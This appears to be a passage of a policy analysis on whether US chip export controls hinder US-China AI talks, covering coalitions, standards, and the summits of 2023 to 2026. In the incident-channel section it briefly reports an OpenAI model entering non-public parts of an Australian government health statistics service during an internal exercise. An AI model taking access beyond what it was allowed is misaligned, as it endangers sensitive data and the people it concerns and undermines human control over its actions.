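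The nuclear precedent suggests a more modest version of the argument. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. It agreed to the hotline while still well behind, but accepted limits on missile launchers only after coming close to parity. One rivalry is weak evidence, but a lead may hinder agreement on mutual limits without preventing agreement on warning systems.

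### Chips and the verification of an agreement

Control over chips might also help enforce limits on AI if the two countries ever agreed on them. An agreement to cap the training of large models would need a way to catch cheating, and chips are much easier to count than software. Inspectors could record where advanced chips go and then check whether the data centres that hold them are doing what their owners declared. Chips could also carry hardware that reports how people use them. Export licences already give Washington some record of who buys American chips, and very few companies can make the most advanced chips.

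Ding thinks the controls could spoil this opportunity. They give China a reason to develop its own high-end chips and may shift supply chains beyond the reach of future American restrictions, which would leave a verification system with less to monitor. Anthropic replies that China is not close to replacing American chips. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

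Those percentages compare Huawei with Nvidia's worldwide output. Within China, domestic companies already supply a large share of AI accelerators, so monitoring only American chips would miss many of the processors in the country Washington most wanted to check. Smuggling adds to the problem, because inspectors would find undeclared chips the hardest to trace. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Any serious agreement would need China's consent to inspections, whoever made the chips, and Washington cannot get that consent through export licences.

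How much these drawbacks matter depends partly on timing. Ding expects AI to take a decade or more to change the balance of power, because armies and economies absorb new technology slowly, and in that time China could build its own chip industry. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, in which case a few years of delay could be decisive. The pace of model improvement in 2026 supports Anthropic's view, but it is still unclear how fast institutions will adopt the models.

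### Dialogue without global governance

The White House announced the new dialogue and incident channel after Xi's visit in September 2026. Kratsios responded that the United States was committed to talking but that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also rejected "a globalist scheme of control", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Washington has also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI.

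Kratsios had said much the same at the Security Council a year earlier, when the United States was alone in opposing multilateral AI governance. This was a sharp change for Washington, which had endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019, joined the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023 and led a General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024. CSIS traces the new position to the administration's view that international bodies favour burdensome regulation and are increasingly open to Chinese influence. The administration would rather write global norms itself, by spreading American chips and models abroad and letting American standards follow. Bessent's plan in May to put "U.S. values" into the rules for AI and "roll those out to the world" fits this approach.

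Pax Silica is the main way of doing so with other governments. About two dozen countries have joined the non-binding framework, including Japan, South Korea and Australia. Members get access to joint investments in AI projects, and the framework encourages them to coordinate their export controls. In June 2026 a wider group of 35 signed a mostly symbolic AI Opportunity Statement.

The State Department then drafted a letter warning those 35 governments that they could not also join China's rival framework. Reuters revealed the draft on 14 August. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the line "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The letter does not name China. *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), which carries the Reuters story, describes the penalty as exclusion from the American-led coalition. In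 mid-August the letter was undated and unsent. Reuters could not establish when Washington would send it or whether the wording would change, and the department would not comment. The letter is therefore evidence only of what American officials were considering.

#### Kazakhstan's two memberships

Kazakhstan shows how difficult such a choice would be to enforce. It joined Pax Silica in June 2026, the first Central Asian country to do so, and helped found WAICO in July. As of August it was the only country known to have joined both, which caused alarm in Washington.

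Kazakhstan borders China and has large reserves of minerals used in advanced chips. If the United States expelled it from Pax Silica, the group would lose the kind of supplier it was created to secure, at a time when China has shown that it will restrict its own mineral exports. If the United States did nothing, other members would learn that they can join both Pax Silica and WAICO with little consequence. The published accounts of WAICO's treaty describe nothing that would stop Kazakhstan from following American export controls, and Pax Silica is not binding. The conflict is political, and Washington would create much of it by insisting that Kazakhstan choose.

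The threat also seems to confirm China's complaint. GAIGI accuses unnamed countries of "forming exclusive groups", and a letter telling governments to leave one group or lose their place in another would help Chinese diplomats make that case. The United States could reply that every alliance sets conditions, and that it can hardly share investment plans with a government that might pass them to Beijing. This is a fair defence of excluding some countries from joint projects, but it is less convincing for coordinated export controls, whose purpose is to keep technology from countries outside the group.

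China's coalition, WAICO, grew from 29 signatories to 38 in the month to mid-August, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026). Eight of the nine new members had signed by the end of July, before the draft letter leaked, so it cannot explain their decision to join.

#### Who writes the rules

Some critics of the administration's position support American technological leadership and think staying away from international forums endangers it. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that even successful export controls do not settle "who writes the rules" in countries where China already sells its AI. Chinese authorities submitted 505 proposals to the two main international standards bodies in 2025, many on AI and the internet.

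Their most concrete example is a Chinese standard for training data. Developers must sample 4,000 items from each source and reject the source if more than 5 per cent contain "illegal and negative" information, a category that covers political criticism. If other countries copied the standard, an American company would have to build a separate censored model for them, censor its main model or leave those markets. Chinese models would already comply. Wong and Fedasiuk acknowledge that China's influence may be smaller than the number of proposals suggests, and that much of its diplomacy is for show.

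The administration answers that countries will adopt the standards of whichever technology they use. Wong and Fedasiuk partly agree, since they regard infrastructure exports as China's most effective way to spread its rules. But the administration's argument depends on other countries choosing American AI, which Washington has made less certain. In June it imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, and the European Union responded by stressing its need for digital sovereignty, as Axios reported in *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*. Even partners that welcome American AI have reason to avoid depending on it completely.

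Wong and Fedasiuk want the United States to compete in multilateral forums, which it could do without joining the Shanghai-based WAICO. Washington could send engineers to standards meetings and diplomats to the UN while keeping every chip control in place. Kratsios's fear of "global governance" is a reason to oppose binding international rules, but a weak reason to leave China to draft the voluntary standards.

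## What happened to the talks while the controls were in force

If the chip controls block cooperation on AI, a new American rule should lead China to break off talks or to keep attending but agree to less, whereas it should change little if the controls and the talks are largely separate. The record of rules and talks is short enough to check case by case.

| Occasion | Latest US move on chips | Result on AI | Did China raise the controls? |
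|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1 November 2023 | New chip rule, 15 days earlier | Declaration on AI risks, signed by 28 countries and the EU | Only indirectly |
| Woodside, California, 15 November 2023 | Same rule, 29 days earlier | Agreement to hold government talks | Yes |
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | Loss of Intel's and Qualcomm's licences to supply Huawei, a week earlier | Exchange of views, no joint text | Yes |
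| UN General Assembly, 1 July 2024 | Same | China's resolution on capacity-building, with US support | In remarks to reporters |
| Lima, 16 November 2024 | Order to TSMC to stop supplying advanced AI chips to Chinese customers, five days earlier | Statement on human control of nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Beijing, 13–15 May 2026 | January rule easing H200 sales | Agreement to resume talks | Reportedly not |
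| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | Same rule | Regular dialogue and incident channel | Commerce Ministry did that month |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Rule on rented computing power, three days earlier | Human involvement in major military decisions (US account) | Two ministries did, two days earlier |

Five of these eight meetings took place within about a month of the United States tightening its controls, and China cancelled none of them. But the list includes only meetings that took place, so it can't show whether the controls prevented others. The best evidence that the controls harmed the talks is the eighteen months between the Lima and Beijing meetings, when the two governments agreed on nothing about AI.

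### Agreements under the Biden administration

Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park two weeks after BIS tightened its chip rule in October 2023. China signed the summit's declaration, which warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, repeated GAIGI's principle that countries of every size have an equal right to develop and use AI, but did not address chips more directly.

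Xi was more direct when he met President Biden at Woodside, near San Francisco, later that month. According to the Chinese account, he told Biden that export controls, investment screening and sanctions seriously harmed China's interests. At the same meeting he agreed to government talks on AI.

Those talks took place in Geneva the following May, and each side published its own summary. Keaten and Chan's *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (2024) reports that the United States raised concerns about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", while China's Foreign Ministry objected to American "restrictions and pressure". The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN gave the phrase as the harsher "restrictions and repression" in *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). In RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), Manoj Harjani, a researcher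 in Singapore, took the objection as a clear reference to export controls.

The Geneva meeting fits the prediction of less substantive talks better than any other case, but the controls are only one possible reason for the lack of results. Harjani notes that neither government expected tangible results from a first meeting, and the Americans brought a grievance of their own. Officials discussed a second round that August but did not hold one before Biden left office.

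The two countries cooperated more at the United Nations. On 1 July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on capacity-building, meaning help for poorer countries with skills, infrastructure and access to AI. The United States supported it, and China had supported an American resolution on safe AI in March. The Chinese text called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". China uses similar language to oppose the chip controls and later helped write such language into WAICO's treaty. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, criticised American restrictions on Chinese AI while speaking to reporters about the resolution.

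Accepting the phrase committed Washington to little, because General Assembly resolutions do not bind governments on such matters and American officials could maintain that a restriction based on national security is not discrimination. Still, the two governments found wording on access to AI that both could support while the chip controls were fully in force. The United States turned against multilateral AI governance in 2025 because a new administration had different views, and China had not withdrawn its cooperation.

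The Lima statement is the strongest evidence against the idea that controls prevent agreement. In May 2024 an American official urged China to match a 2022 US commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. In November Biden and Xi jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use them, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. Xi also objected to the controls, telling Biden that a great power should not pursue a "small yard, high fence". China probably gave up little, since nobody had publicly suggested that it planned to let AI launch its missiles. But the statement changed China's public position, and it came days after Washington cut Chinese companies off from some of TSMC's production.

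### Why the dialogue lapsed in 2025

BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory two weeks after Lima and proposed worldwide chip licensing six weeks after that. The long gap in the talks began at the same time, as critics of the controls would predict.

The American government also changed during this time. President Trump cancelled Biden's main executive order on AI safety on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. In February the United States refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which China signed. By April each country had imposed tariffs of more than 100 per cent on the other. Harjani had warned a year earlier that a Trump administration might suspend the AI talks.

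China, by contrast, seems to have stayed interested. It never announced that it was suspending the dialogue. Xi met Trump in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, a month after Washington tightened its trade blacklist. According to the Chinese account, Xi named AI among the fields with good prospects for cooperation.

The gap in talks also continued after the United States began to relax its chip policy in July 2025, and the governments did not agree to resume them until May 2026. A loss of interest in Washington, made worse by the trade war, explains this timing better than Chinese anger over chips does. The controls may have contributed by giving Chinese officials less reason to press for a second round.

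### How the talks resumed

The May 2026 agreement in Beijing led to the first US-China dialogue on AI under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Critics of the controls can reasonably cite the agreement as a case where relaxation helped, since it came four months after BIS eased its policy on the H200. But Nvidia had not delivered any H200s by then, and Beijing was soon limiting the imports itself, which complicates that argument.

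There were other motives for the talks. Former American officials thought they would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Chinese commentators expected Washington to tighten its controls further even as it prepared for the talks, Asia Times (2026) reported that summer. If Chinese officials shared this expectation, they took part despite it.

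The first session was part of a trade negotiation. Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York on 20 September for economic talks that also covered AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism".

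This arrangement makes it easier to link the subjects under negotiation than it was in 2024, when China's Foreign Ministry published the account of the Geneva talks. Bessent and He now deal with tariffs, market access and AI together. China's Commerce Ministry, which speaks for the Chinese side in the trade talks, also administers China's export controls and protests against the American ones. Either delegation could offer a concession on one subject in return for a concession on another without involving a different part of its government.

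#### The September agreement

Days later, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical in substance. In both, the governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government "in November 2026".

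The two sides use different terms, however. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that both leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese statement uses "AI" throughout. The difference is trivial in itself, but it is a reason for caution when only the American side reports that Xi agreed to something.

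The incident channel is, at least in principle, the most practical result of the three years. As of mid-November, neither government had explained who would staff it, which incidents they should report or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

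OpenAI disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June. The company reported no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. The published terms do not make clear whether a similar intrusion into a Chinese system would meet the threshold for a required call to Beijing.

China continued to support the dialogue in public. On 28 September Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun described it as part of building a stable relationship with the United States, Xinhua reported. But on 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked when the first meeting under the new mechanism would take place, and Guo's colleague Mao Ning referred the question to "the competent authorities", according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

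### November 2026

The events of November come closest to a direct test, because the new rule came only three days before the summit. Trade preparations were going smoothly. The new Board of Trade, which handles tariff cuts on less sensitive goods, held its first meeting by video on 13 November. BIS filed its rule on rented computing power on Monday the 16th, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the next day. The rule took effect on Thursday the 19th, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

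Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The leaders talked for about an hour. As host of the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, Xi could easily have shown displeasure, but he also had a strong interest in keeping the summit calm, so the welcome is weak evidence that he was relaxed about the chip rule.

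The two governments' accounts of what Trump and Xi agreed on AI do not match. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, and he counted this among the trip's main achievements. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention military AI. According to Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", and Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence.

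The two accounts are compatible, because human control over AI in general would include military AI. But Xi had made the same general demand in Shanghai in July, so the Chinese account contains no new commitment. Both governments published the nuclear pledge after Lima, so it is much firmer evidence of agreement.

Bessent's own descriptions also vary, as AsiaOne quotes them. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human. The first version would require human involvement when a drone chooses a target, while the second would let the drone choose alone once a commander had ordered the attack. Most of the current dispute over autonomous weapons concerns choices of that kind, so the second version would leave most of it unresolved.

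Neither account includes a compromise on chips. Bessent said that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy and that Washington had curtailed remote access. Xi asked in general terms for both sides to "address each other's concerns" on trade. The summit went ahead without the United States withdrawing the rule. China still got something it wanted, an agreement to draw up an action plan for what Xi calls "strategic stability".

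#### The promised exchange and the threatened countermeasures

Two days before the leaders met, neither government had announced a date for the AI exchange due that month. The Straits Times had described it as a Shenzhen dialogue, but neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview mentions a separate session. The leaders' own discussion of AI is a poor substitute for one, because even if they endorsed a principle, their officials would still have to settle how the incident channel works.

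China threatened countermeasures only if the United States persisted with the rule, and it set no deadline. The rule's 90-day licensing period had barely begun, so Beijing had reason to wait and see how strictly Washington would apply it. A week later, China kept the metals ban suspended, but it may still have retaliated in another way, because officials can slow export licences or customs checks without announcing it.

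### Where China does use linkage

China has stopped talks in one field to protest about another. In July 2024, the month of its UN resolution on AI, it suspended talks with the United States on nuclear arms control and non-proliferation because Washington kept selling arms to Taiwan. The two sides had held only one round, in November 2023. In August 2022 China also suspended talks on climate change and cancelled several military meetings after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

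Beijing announced both suspensions and gave its reasons. It has made no comparable announcement about AI talks and chips, despite many opportunities. The more likely explanation for the two cases together is that Taiwan matters more to China than chips do, because China regards it as its own territory. China may also have had little to lose by suspending the nuclear talks. Harjani cites estimates of about 500 Chinese warheads at the start of 2024, up from 350 in 2021, against 3,708 American ones, and a country expanding a much smaller arsenal has little to gain from discussing limits. That would not explain the climate suspension, because the climate talks threatened no comparable military programme.

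China has tended to retaliate over chips by restricting mineral exports, as with its metals ban of December 2024. In September 2025 BIS extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. Ten days later China announced its broadest rare-earth controls, and in November the two governments suspended both measures. Threatening to leave the AI talks would probably have achieved less, since the Trump administration had shown little interest in them.

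The same leverage makes the talks of 2026 hard to interpret. During Xi's visit in September, the governments extended their trade truce by two months, and the White House said they were still working to restore rare earth shipments, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The truce now runs until 10 January 2027. Washington was also holding back more than $14 billion in arms for Taiwan, and Trump had called such sales "a very good negotiating chip", according to the Heritage Foundation (2026). Each side therefore had reasons unrelated to AI to stay polite. Beijing might have reacted more strongly to the November rule if it had not wanted the truce extended or the arms package delayed.

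American officials also choose when to issue rules. They can hold one back before a delicate meeting or issue it when they think China will not walk out. If they judge this well, the talks will seem able to survive any tightening, even if a rule issued at a worse moment would have ended them.

Nobody can know what China would have agreed to without the controls. It might have accepted a second round of talks in 2024 or clear thresholds for the incident channel, or it might have offered the same general principles. The terms it accepted at Bletchley, in Lima and in the published texts of 2026 required no visible change to its AI industry or armed forces. A harder test would come if Washington asked for a major concession, such as inspections of data centres or a limit on training, while the chip controls remained in place.
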